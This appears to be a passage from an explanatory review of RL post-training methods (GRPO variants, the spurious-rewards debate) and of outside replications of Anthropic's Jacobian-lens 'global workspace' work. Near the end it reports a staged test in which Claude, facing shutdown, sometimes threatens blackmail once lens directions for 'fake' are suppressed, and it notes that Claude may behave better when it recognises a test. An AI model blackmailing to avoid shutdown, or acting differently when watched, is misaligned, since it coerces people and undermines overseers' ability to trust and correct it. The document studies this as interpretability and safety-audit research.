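| 4 of 8 | 0.500 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.331 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.125 / −0.875 | 2.65 | 0.875 |

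Without division by the standard deviation, a problem that the model solves half the time gets 2.3 times the total weight of one that it solves once in eight tries. With the division, it gets only 1.5 times the weight. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains this less accurately, saying that near-certain prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the single answer that differs from the rest (2.65, against 1.00 for each answer to an evenly split prompt), but the evenly split prompt still has the largest total weight.

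GRPO also divides by the length of each answer, and Liu and colleagues found that this creates a second bias, because long wrong answers receive a smaller penalty per token than short ones. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.0058 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000. DeepSeek had reported that answers grew steadily longer while it trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, and Liu and colleagues suggested that this bias could be part of the reason. They found the same division in several open-source versions of PPO, some older than GRPO. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops both divisions.

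Later summaries contradict one another about how GRPO treats long answers. *DCPO* (2025) credits the work on DAPO, another variant, with the observation that long answers have too much influence under GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with work from 2025, says that GRPO underweights the tokens of long answers, as the formula implies. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that GRPO favoured short answers, while Liu and colleagues expected it to lengthen them. Both can happen, because dividing by length favours short answers when they are correct and long ones when they are wrong.

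The measured effect of the corrections is small or depends on the task. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and found that dividing by the standard deviation generally lowered the final results. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants on a one-billion-parameter model. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. The larger gap, 1.8 points, is about the same as the 1.5-point difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs, and 80 steps is a very short training run.

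DAPO, from the Chinese company ByteDance, also discards any group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The model learns nothing from those groups because their advantages are zero, so discarding them mainly makes room for more useful prompts. This step brought no gain in the comparison of PPO, GRPO and DAPO.

### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) used GRPO with randomly assigned rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight maths model from Alibaba. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards.

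Random rewards don't depend on whether an answer is right, so the pushes up and down should cancel out. Shao and colleagues argued that the clip prevents this. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the argument with a token that has a probability of 0.85. With ε = 0.2, its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, but it can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, where the clipped formula pushes it back up on average. Tokens that the model already favours would therefore become more likely even with random rewards. Shao and colleagues identified one habit that grew in this way, which they called code reasoning, where the model writes Python-like code as part of its solution without running it. The share of answers with code reasoning rose from 65% to over 90%, and for this model the habit is associated with correct answers. Llama 3 and OLMo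 2, two other open-weight families, often did not improve.

Some headline figures in *Spurious Rewards* changed between versions. On their web page, Shao and colleagues claimed gains of "15-20+ points" for every kind of false reward. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote an abstract, presumably from an early draft, in which a reward for correct formatting alone brought 16.4 points and correct rewards 28.8. In the first arXiv abstract, these figures are 13.8 and 29.1. The abstract of the February 2026 revision reports only the random and correct rewards, as does the peer-reviewed version at ICML 2026. The figure for random rewards stayed at 21.4 points throughout.

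Chandak and colleagues raised the first objection, in a web post about seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They found that most of the papers reported lower scores for the untrained Qwen models than Alibaba's own reports or standardised tests did. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one, so some of the reported gains could come from better prompts and settings rather than training. Chandak and colleagues concede that their comparison isn't fully fair, because Alibaba gave the model worked examples before testing it and some of the papers didn't.

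Wu and colleagues supported the objection by showing that the untrained Qwen maths model scored much worse when they wrapped each problem in the official chat template, the fixed layout for conversations. Training with rewards brought its score roughly back to the level it reached without the template, so part of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the format.

### The search for a cause

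Wu and colleagues also proposed that Qwen's training data was contaminated, meaning that it contained test problems and their solutions. They gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, whose problems appeared after Qwen's release, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly. These results are hard to explain without contamination.

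A contaminated benchmark doesn't prove that contamination caused the gains. To test that, Wu and colleagues trained on newly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, made it fail. They took this as proof that memorisation explained the earlier result. But long expressions with many decimals differ from competition problems in more ways than being new to the model, and the team had to replace the right-or-wrong reward with a graded one. On shorter expressions, random and incorrect rewards sometimes still brought small, unsteady gains, which the team attributed to the model learning the format.

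In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, presented at ICML 2026, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside the Qwen model that Shao and colleagues had trained on false rewards. They copied the trained model's activations, layer by layer, into the version from before that training. The earlier version then recovered many of the new correct answers, especially when the activations came from the components in layers 18 to 20 that process each token separately. The team could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling some neurons in those layers up or down. Llama showed no comparable pattern.

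This is good evidence that false rewards changed something local and specific in Qwen. It is weaker evidence that Qwen had memorised the answers, because Yan and colleagues classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model learned to solve, or whose answer it merely learned to format, would also count as leaked. They themselves suspected formatting on LiveMathBench, where the model improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards.

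Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved more without it. Random rewards also improved models outside the Qwen-Math line. The accuracy of one, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. That run, which didn't use the clip, collapsed around step 150. The Llama result is a poor test of contamination, though, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the base model and the teacher showed signs of contamination on MATH-500.

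Their third explanation is that strong models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for the random rewards to reinforce. Their formula for the damage is n(G − n) ÷ G, where n of the G answers are correct. For 16 answers, the damage falls from 4 when half are correct to 3 when 12 are correct, as they predict. But it is also 3 when only 4 are correct, so by this formula a weak model suffers no more damage than a strong one. To distinguish the two, they need a further argument about which kind of mistake causes the damage.

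Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the answers a model learns from and the effect of the model itself. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training on web text and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more carefully selected, task-focused data. Each version wrote answers to newly generated maths problems. Both versions then learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each.

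| Source of the answers | Stage in training | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier stage | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later stage | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later stage | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later stage gained more from the same material, so the gains depend on something in the model as well as on the quality of the answers. Memorised solutions can't explain the gains because the problems were new, although the later stage may have practised problems of the same type. The 80% is less impressive than it looks because it came from a single run that gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 runs in that row gained about 0.4 points on average. Mao and colleagues define a model's "reachability" by its expected result, but their most striking comparisons use the best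 run.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, still treats the cause as an open question because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Whatever the cause, a Qwen model's higher score on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a training method improves reasoning. In the ICML version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several model families and training with false rewards as a control, similar to a placebo group.

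### Which names lasted

The table lists the main methods in order. PPO and DPO remain useful for comparison. GRPO is now the usual starting point for tasks where a program can check the answer.

| Method | Introduced | What it changed | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with human feedback | 2017; for assistants 2022 | Reward model, critic and clip | Still a comparison method for training agents |
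| DPO | 2023 | Trains on pairs without a reward model | The baseline that 19 variants failed to beat clearly |
| IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO | 2023–24 | Another loss, or another kind of feedback | Mostly in comparisons and surveys |
| GRPO | February 2024 | Group average replaces the critic | Default for checkable tasks |
| Dr. GRPO | March 2025 | Removes both divisions | Used under its own name |
| DAPO | 2025 | Separate upper and lower clip limits; skips unanimous groups; averages over all tokens | Parts of it serve as common settings |
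| GSPO | 2025 | One probability ratio per answer instead of one per token | Appears in overviews and comparisons |
| CISPO | 2025 | Clips the probability ratios themselves | Failed in Li's small-scale test |
| GiGPO | 2025 | Adds comparisons within the group for agents that act in many steps | Used beside GRPO and PPO |

Reports on open models show what developers choose when they want others to build on their work. With *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi released a small nine-billion-parameter model, training tasks with automatic checkers, and software for reinforcement learning. The baselines it published for outside researchers use GRPO, which it names explicitly. This shows which method Xiaomi expects its readers to know, though not exactly how it trained its largest models.

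Researchers made similar choices when training agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for such training, and *MetaResearcher* (2026) calls it a cornerstone. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses GRPO for its main experiments and reaches the same conclusion when it repeats them with GiGPO and PPO. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses Dr. GRPO throughout.

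Of the many variants of GRPO, only DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO appear regularly in the 2026 overviews, and even these are used partly as settings for GRPO. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), for example, adopts DAPO's modifications and sets the KL penalty to zero as "standard practice", although the original GRPO included the penalty. Two papers that both use the name "GRPO" may therefore use different formulas, so readers have to check the settings in the appendix before comparing their results.

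New variants of GRPO are still appearing. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) lists several, including one that replaces the group mean with the median and another that splits each group into subgroups. MetaResearcher also lists Stratified GRPO, AT-GRPO and Dr. MAS. Each paper tends to use its own notation, which makes the changes hard to compare. *UNIPO* (2026) is an interactive tool for viewing the formulas side by side.

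Secondhand descriptions of a method are unreliable. *APPO* (2026) describes CISPO, which comes from the MiniMax-M1 model project, as clipping at the level of the whole answer, whereas Li describes it as clipping token by token. In Li's own test, CISPO lowered a small model's GSM8K score from 19.6% to 0.15%. Li marks this result as pathological, and a drop that large suggests a faulty set-up more than a useless method.

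The names have changed since PPO, but the procedure hardly has. The model writes answers, something scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with an expected score and shifts the answers' probabilities by a limited amount. A newcomer who understands the worked example of eight answers can read most GRPO papers by asking which term has changed. DPO differs somewhat because it learns from a fixed set of pairs of answers, but it also raises the probability of preferred answers relative to others and keeps the model near its starting point.

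The weak part of the procedure, the scoring, has also stayed the same. A reward model can overrate bad text, and a test can reward memorization or formatting. Li's figures suggest that readers should check whether a method's gains extend beyond the task used in training. At 1.5 billion parameters, his five methods differed by 19.3 points on the training task, but by less than half a point on average across three tests of general reasoning.

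## What happened when outsiders repeated headline results

Researchers made progress on the question of random rewards because anyone can download Qwen2.5-Math-7B, retrain it and look inside it. Nobody outside Anthropic can do that with Claude, so outsiders have to check claims about its internal activity on another model. If they get a different result, they can't easily tell whether the claim was wrong, the other model works differently or their own code has a bug. Several teams have already tried to repeat parts of Anthropic's July 2026 article on a "global workspace" using open-weight models, and their attempts show how far outside checks can get under these conditions.

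### How the Jacobian lens works

At each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the score, the more likely the token is to come next. The Jacobian lens estimates a table like this for the middle layers, where the model has none.

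In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's team starts from the residual stream at one layer and calculates how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the last layer, at the same token and at every later one. The resulting table of rates is a Jacobian. The team averages these tables over token positions and a thousand prompts, which gives one table, J, per layer. To read an activation h, it calculates

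scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the unembedding matrix, "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns them into probabilities.

A small example shows what J adds. Suppose h = (1, 4) and the vocabulary has two words. The unembedding matrix uses the first number as the score for *France* and the second as the score for *China*. The logit lens, an older tool, applies this matrix directly to h and gets *China*, by 4 to 1. But suppose the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers. Then J × h = (4, 1), and the Jacobian lens gets *France*. Earlier layers don't store words in the same way as the last layer, so the two tools agree near the end of a model and differ earlier.

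The averaging separates what an activation generally leads the model to say from how the model uses it in one prompt. An activation for France would raise the score for *Paris* in a question about capitals and for *euro* in a question about currencies. Over a thousand prompts, these effects should mostly average out, while the tendency to mention France remains.

Each word therefore has its own direction at each layer. In the example, the direction for *France* is (0, 1) and the direction for *China* is (1, 0). Researchers can edit an activation by swapping the amounts along two directions and leaving the rest unchanged. Swapping them here turns (1, 4) into (4, 1), and the lens then outputs *China*.

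The J-space consists of activations that combine a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. Despite its name, it isn't a separate region of the network. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so without a limit on how many directions to combine, the J-space might include every possible activation. Gurnee and colleagues call that limit somewhat arbitrary. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance.

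### What Anthropic reported

When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8. The word *spider* is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through the layers. When the team swapped *spider* for *ant*, Claude answered 6. The team also swapped *France* for *China* on questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency, and Claude gave the right answers for China. This is the main reason for the word "workspace", since it suggests the model stores an intermediate result once and many later computations use it.

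The team also tested whether directions outside the J-space worked just as well. They recorded Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to switch its choice to another item. The new item reached Claude's five most likely answers in 88% of trials with the lens's own directions, 59% with the J-space part of the concept, and 5% with the remainder, although the team had scaled all the changes to the same size. When they also held the relevant J-space readings at their original values, the remainder had no effect.

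Other edits affected some abilities but not others. When the team swapped *Spanish* for *French* while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. When the team removed the strongest J-space contents at every point in a text, Claude still classified sentiment and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but according to Anthropic its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero.

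### Four claims in one article

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the specialists Anthropic invited to comment on the article, divides it into four claims. The scientific claim is that a model has a "cognitive space" in which it stores some of its intermediate results. The methodological claim is that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens can both find this space, and that the Jacobian lens is better at it. The pragmatic claim is that the Jacobian lens is useful in practice, for instance to auditors who suspect a model of hidden aims. The philosophical claim is that the space resembles a global workspace.

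Nanda believes the scientific claim and finds it by far the most interesting, though he admits he already suspected such a space existed. A model that solves (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to store the 7 somewhere, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. He also explains why a tool based on words should find such intermediate results. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", earlier research suggests that a model looks up *basketball*, *Chicago* and much else as soon as it reaches "Jordan", before it has processed the rest of the sentence. Many later computations may need *basketball*, so storing it in one consistent direction is useful. Some of those computations end with the model outputting the word, and the lens detects that connection.

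He is less sure of the article's account of how the space is organised. He thinks some of this evidence could have other explanations or might not hold for other models. He also expects the lens to miss any concept that has no token of its own. For example, many models split numbers into single digits, so they have no token for twenty-two.

Nanda is persuaded by the methodological claim but points out that the improvement comes mainly from counting a word's chance of appearing later in the text. In Anthropic's comparisons, versions of the Jacobian lens that consider only the next token score just slightly better than the logit lens.

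He is only somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful. He would use it to suggest explanations for a model's odd behaviour, which an auditor would then have to check by other means. He expects many false positives and wouldn't be surprised if the lens failed to help in any given investigation, though he says the same of nearly every existing interpretability method. The philosophical claim interests him least, and he offers no strong opinion on it. Neuroscientists drawn to the article by its title are probably most interested in that claim, so they will be reading for the one that its best-informed outside reviewer didn't assess.

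### The replication on Qwen

Anthropic sent Nanda an advance draft, and he repeated some of its experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two researchers he supervises through the MATS training programme. They used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A coding agent given the paper wrote the lens "pretty well", though Nanda recommends checking the agent's work.

Computing a lens takes one backward calculation through the model for each number in the residual stream, repeated for each prompt. Qwen 3.6 27B has 5,120 numbers in its stream, according to *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), a later test on the same model. The thousand prompts that Anthropic used would therefore take about 5.1 million backward calculations. Nanda's team used 25 passages of 128 tokens, which took 128,000. Anthropic's own tests had shown that ten prompts worked almost as well as a thousand. *Probing the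 "Conscious" Mind* (2026), which applied the method to a model that handles images as well as text, also supports using fewer prompts, since the similarities between layers looked almost the same with 100 prompts as with 1,000.

The table lists what Nanda's team found.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Grouping the layers by similarity | Groups appear, but less cleanly than in Claude |
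| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Finding the same concept across languages | Replicated, for reading and for editing |
| Recognising a misspelt word | Replicated |
| Finding an associated concept | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as success because the test accepted only one answer |
| Recalling a fact in several steps | Editing the middle step worked, but editing the final answer worked better |
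| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that his team replicated the core claims. That's fair if the core is the ability to read unspoken concepts. But the last three rows test whether the model uses those concepts to reason, and his team couldn't reproduce the evidence that he says impressed him most, Anthropic's edits to intermediate steps. He suggests that experimental mistakes or a weaker model could explain the failures on rhymes and arithmetic.

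Nanda's explanation for the fact-recall result is more specific. He thinks the facts Qwen could recall were too easy and included too many pairs, such as a country and its capital, whose directions in the model overlap. Take the sentence "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If the model reasons in steps, it finds *France* and then looks up its capital. But it may instead store *Paris* as roughly "French" plus "capital city". In that case, editing *France* to *China* would push the answer towards Beijing without any second step, because the two directions overlap. Researchers can separate these explanations by also editing the answer directly. In Claude's middle layers, editing *France* worked much better than editing *Paris*, which favours reasoning in steps. In Qwen, editing the answer always worked at least as well as editing the intermediate step.

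The team also found something that isn't in Anthropic's article. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that each hold a whole phrase, and the lens showed tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" after ambiguous lines, such as the first line of a poem. When the team pushed the model's activity away from these tokens, its replies were more likely to miss a pun. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the joke, but after the intervention it praised the egg's nutritional value. The team chose prompts where the tokens were prominent and tried only two per category. Deleting the tokens had little effect. Nanda presents the finding as preliminary and can't rule out that the stronger push just damaged the model.

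### Tests on other open models

Anthropic released its code, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection linked to Blank's work, offers ready-made lenses for eight models, so anyone can now try the lens without calculating one. The collection includes the R-lens, a variant that changes how the backward calculation works. Beginners can start with *J-Space*, a plain introduction that works through a small reproduction on an open model.

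*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested whether the directions matter to a model's answers by removing one direction and counting how many correct answers stayed correct. Removing the direction for the concept in the question left a Qwen model with 72% of its correct answers, compared with 97% after removing a control direction. Two looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly, kept 71% and 61%. Removing the direction for the answer had a larger effect, leaving Qwen with 53%, one looped model with 19% and the other with none.

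The control supports Anthropic's basic point, because deleting the right direction did far more harm than deleting another one. But the damage to Qwen was much milder than the near-total loss of multi-step reasoning in Claude. The results are compatible because Anthropic removed all the strongest contents throughout the text. Still, Qwen evidently has other ways to reach many of its answers, and the researchers describe its middle layers as more distributed.

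*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested a small OpenAI model from 2019 and found that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens in all 11 layers. The Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer 11,184th in the first layer and only 405th in the ninth. Increasing the data from 30 passages to 150 gave nearly the same result, so a shortage of data probably isn't the cause. GPT-2 may be too small to have the organisation Anthropic describes, or there may have been a mistake in building the lens. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the two lenses agree closely in a model's last several layers, but on GPT-2 the Jacobian lens reached single-digit ranks only in the very last one. This doesn't refute results on far larger models, but it is a reason not to assume that the lens works on every language model.

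*A Bag of Concepts?* tested whether the J-space records who plays which role. A model that reads about a lawyer and a judge has to keep track of which of them did what, and a list of active words doesn't contain that information. The paper reports a null result on Qwen 3.6 27B and two of Google's Gemma 3 models. This result calls for some caution because, on Qwen, even a test that used the complete activation for the relevant word got only 59.4% right on new pairs of people. The information may have been hard to find anywhere in that activation, not just in the J-space. If the result holds, it limits what "workspace" can mean, because reasoning about people usually depends on who did what to whom.

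### Erik Hoel's objections

Erik Hoel, who works on theories of consciousness, argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* that Anthropic's method nearly guarantees its conclusion. Traditional versions of global workspace theory describe separate modules and activity that loops back through the brain, and language models have neither. Hoel writes that Anthropic dropped most of these requirements and kept reportability and the abilities that naturally go with it. But the Jacobian lens measures how strongly an activation disposes the model to say a word, which is a form of reportability. If a theory equates consciousness with reportable information, and researchers test it with an instrument that finds reportable information, no result could count against the theory. Hoel calls this "strict dependency", because the theory's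 predictions and the evidence for them have the same source.

He finds support in Anthropic's own comparison. The logit lens measures what the model would output even more directly, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it captures much of the same structure.

Hoel's argument is strong against the philosophical claim but weaker against the scientific one. The definition does imply a link between the lens and Claude's reports, which Gurnee and colleagues say they expected. But it doesn't guarantee that changing *spider* to *ant* will change a count of legs, or that Claude will keep writing in Spanish after an edit that makes it name the language as French. Hoel finds such results unsurprising because he doubts that a model could have reportable information without using it for internal reasoning. He still calls the article interesting on how reportable information may help with multi-step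 reasoning.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study AI consciousness and whom Anthropic also invited to comment, partly share his concern. They don't find it obvious or predictable that the lens's directions would have all these effects. But they note that the lens picks directions that strongly influence future words, which makes it less surprising that many parts of the network respond to those directions.

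One of Anthropic's results depends much less on the definition of the lens. The team calculated a separate lens for each layer, so neighbouring layers did not have to look alike, yet the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell into three blocks. The lens shows little that makes sense in the early layers, the middle layers form the proposed workspace, and the last few represent the word the model is about to produce. The team measured similarity between layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same tokens relative to one another. Two layers with the same arrangement score 1, even if one is a rotated copy of the other.

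Hoel objects to this structure partly because Anthropic had no principled test for where the workspace ends and the final block begins. He notes that the team itself describes its boundary as "somewhat post-hoc". He also cites an analysis by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect, who appears to have used Anthropic's code to make the same chart for a range of open models. Those charts showed no sharp three-part structure. Hoel describes the analysis as early and not an exact replication, and he is careful not to rely on it too heavily.

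Two other tests suggest he is right about the sharpness. On Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda saw similar blocks, but they were less clean, and the middle one seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* found a broad difference between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, even with a lens built from a single prompt. Anthropic's article had already noted that the change is more gradual in some models and that its charts exaggerate the sharpness because they include only some layers. The grouping of layers therefore seems real, but the clean division into three appears mostly in one chart of one model.

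Hoel's last complaint about the release is its size. He compares the release to a "Gish gallop", the debating tactic of making more arguments than an opponent can answer in the time available. He admits he couldn't address every experiment and doubts the article will ever go through peer review. Nanda, by contrast, saw a draft in advance and had Anthropic's help with follow-up questions. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply to Hoel.

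### An article that changed as the commentators read it

Hoel criticised the finished article, whereas Dehaene and Naccache commented while Anthropic was still revising it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they set their discussion of findings made after their first draft in a different typeface, so readers can see what their questions led to.

For example, the two neuroscientists first objected that the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, when most estimates of human working memory are three or four. They suspected that many of the 25 were near-duplicates. Anthropic then analyzed the J-space further and found only one or two coherent ideas per layer, and about six in total.

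Another result came from a standard psychological test of deliberate control. Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was told either to name the country or to name a different one. When Anthropic removed *France* from the later workspace layers, Claude became less likely to say it under either instruction. When Anthropic removed it from the earlier layers, Claude could still name France, but it also said France about five times as often when told to name a different country. The early representation seems to matter most when the model has to hold back the obvious answer.

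Dehaene and Naccache also proposed adapting an experiment on memory across a delay. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested a version in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, a sequence that begins with *violin* always ends with *river*. In preliminary results, removing J-space contents impaired prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent.

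The commentators improved the article in ways that ordinary reviewers rarely can, because reviewers who ask for new experiments may wait months for them. But only Anthropic could run these tests on Claude, so readers of the Dehaene and colleagues collection have to accept the results as reported.

Butlin and his co-authors distinguish three claims, which a newcomer can use to follow the whole dispute. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a single stream, with shared rules for what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream has the features of a global workspace in the traditional theory, including modules that receive whatever the workspace broadcasts. Butlin's group thinks the evidence strongly supports the first claim and suggests, but does not establish, the second.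 Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of clearly separate modules.

The three versions matter because the tests on Claude can't always distinguish them. For example, the capacity limit would be good evidence of a single stream, but the lens counts only concepts that have their own token. If the real workspace also holds other concepts, such as "dog as the one who acts", the count will be too low. The null result in *A Bag of Concepts?* concerns this kind of concept.

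### Introspection in Claude and in open models

The July article builds on Anthropic's earlier work on introspection, in which researchers plant a concept in a model's activity, tell the model that this may have happened and ask what it notices. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test with directions from the lens, and Claude reported the planted concept in most trials. For example, when they planted *lightning* while Claude was reading the question, it reported a thought about lightning at the right point in its answer and didn't mention the word earlier. When they planted the part of a concept outside the J-space, Claude seldom reported it, even when they made the signal several times stronger.

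Hoel also doubts that "introspection" is the right word. He says that with proper controls, explanations that don't compare the model to a person fit the earlier results better. A planted concept might just make the model more likely to say the word for it, whatever the question. The timing of Claude's answer is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, but it doesn't show that Claude observes its own activity the way people do.

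Independent tests suggest the effect isn't unique to Claude, though they make it look less stable. *Research Notes*, a personal research site, reports 24,600 trials on open-weight models of six sizes. Detection of planted concepts improved from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters but fell at 32 billion. The site's author attributes the drop to training on human feedback, because a version of the model with further training on code gave the strongest signal. A newcomer who tested only the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model would have concluded that the ability disappears in larger models. The scores also depend on another language model that judged whether each answer counted as detection, and aligning that judge with Anthropic's method took a separate study.

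Viswanath repeated the split between the J-space part and the rest on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model reported the J-space part immediately but never reported the rest. The unreported part still influenced its behaviour, and a natural language autoencoder could describe it even when the model denied having the thought. This fits Anthropic's results and matters for auditors, because a model's own reports, and perhaps the lens as well, can miss activity that steers its behaviour.

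The weak point is how Viswanath separated the two parts. He tried several sizes for the J-space part and used the one that gave the cleanest results, which makes the separation look sharper than it is. He asks whether a less arbitrary method exists. A stricter test would choose the size using one set of concepts and measure the effect on another.

### What closed models prevent outsiders from checking

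The table compares the main claims by how outsiders could test them.

| Claim | Outside test | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| The lens reveals unspoken concepts | Experiments on several open models | Held on larger models, failed on GPT-2 |
| Deleting a concept's direction changes answers | Qwen and two looped models | Held, with milder damage than in Claude |
| Editing an intermediate step redirects reasoning | Qwen 3.6 27B | Not confirmed |
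| The layers form three sharp blocks | Charts of several open models | Looser groups |
| Models report mainly the J-space part of a planted concept | One Llama model | Held |
| The lens exposes hidden motives in Claude | None possible from outside | Rests on Anthropic's work |
| The J-space resembles a global workspace | Argument over definitions | Disputed |

Claims about the Jacobian lens as a tool held up best when outsiders tested them. An outsider can compute a lens on a model that costs little to run and check whether the words it outputs make sense. Outside groups have also re-run attribution graphs on open models, but someone first has to train transcoders for each model. The Jacobian lens needs no training and has fewer settings to choose, which helps explain why outsiders tested it so soon.

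Results about reasoning didn't transfer as well, and Claude's closed weights matter most for these results. Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from tasks that a capable model can solve without writing anything down. A 27-billion-parameter model can't do many of them, so Nanda had to write easier questions. With those, he couldn't tell genuine reasoning steps from overlapping directions, so he could neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's result. To check it properly, someone would need a stronger open model, or Anthropic would have to let outsiders run their own prompts through the lens on Claude.

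Nanda's team also built a lens for Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger open model, in about an hour on eight data-centre processors using four prompts, so scale itself isn't the obstacle. The lens did reasonably well on their evaluations, but they didn't check it closely.

Outsiders are least able to check the cases that matter most to safety. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude never threatened blackmail, but the lens showed the words *fake* and *fictional* before Claude had written anything. When Anthropic suppressed the directions for those words and related ones, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic infers that Claude may have behaved well partly because it recognised the scenario as a test.

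Nanda finds it fairly persuasive that the words appeared, but he has doubts about the suppression. Pushing activity away from *fake* also makes the model less likely to write that the scenario is fake, and that alone could change the rest of its answer. An experimenter could test this by banning those words from the output while leaving the activity alone. If blackmail increased just as much, the lens would have shown little about hidden awareness. Nobody outside Anthropic can run that control on Sonnet 4.5.

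Outsiders also can't repeat Anthropic's comparison of Claude before and after post-training, because Anthropic doesn't release the earlier model. When a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine without seeming to realise the risk, the post-trained model's J-space contains *WARNING* while it is still reading the message. Before post-training, the warning appears only once the model has begun its reply. Anthropic interprets this as post-training giving the workspace the assistant's point of view. Outsiders can look for a similar change in open-weight models that are released in both versions.

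Even the three blocks are hard to verify. Hoel complains that Anthropic shows the sharp version only for Sonnet 4.5, and that nobody outside the company knows how it built that model. Anthropic could answer part of his objection without releasing any weights by publishing the complete chart, with every layer, for each Claude model in the study.

Nanda would like to build a lens for Google's Gemini that he could use in safety audits. A test on Gemini would avoid the weakness of his work on Qwen, because Gemini is much closer to Claude in ability. But Gemini is closed too, so outsiders would have to rely on Google's account of the result.

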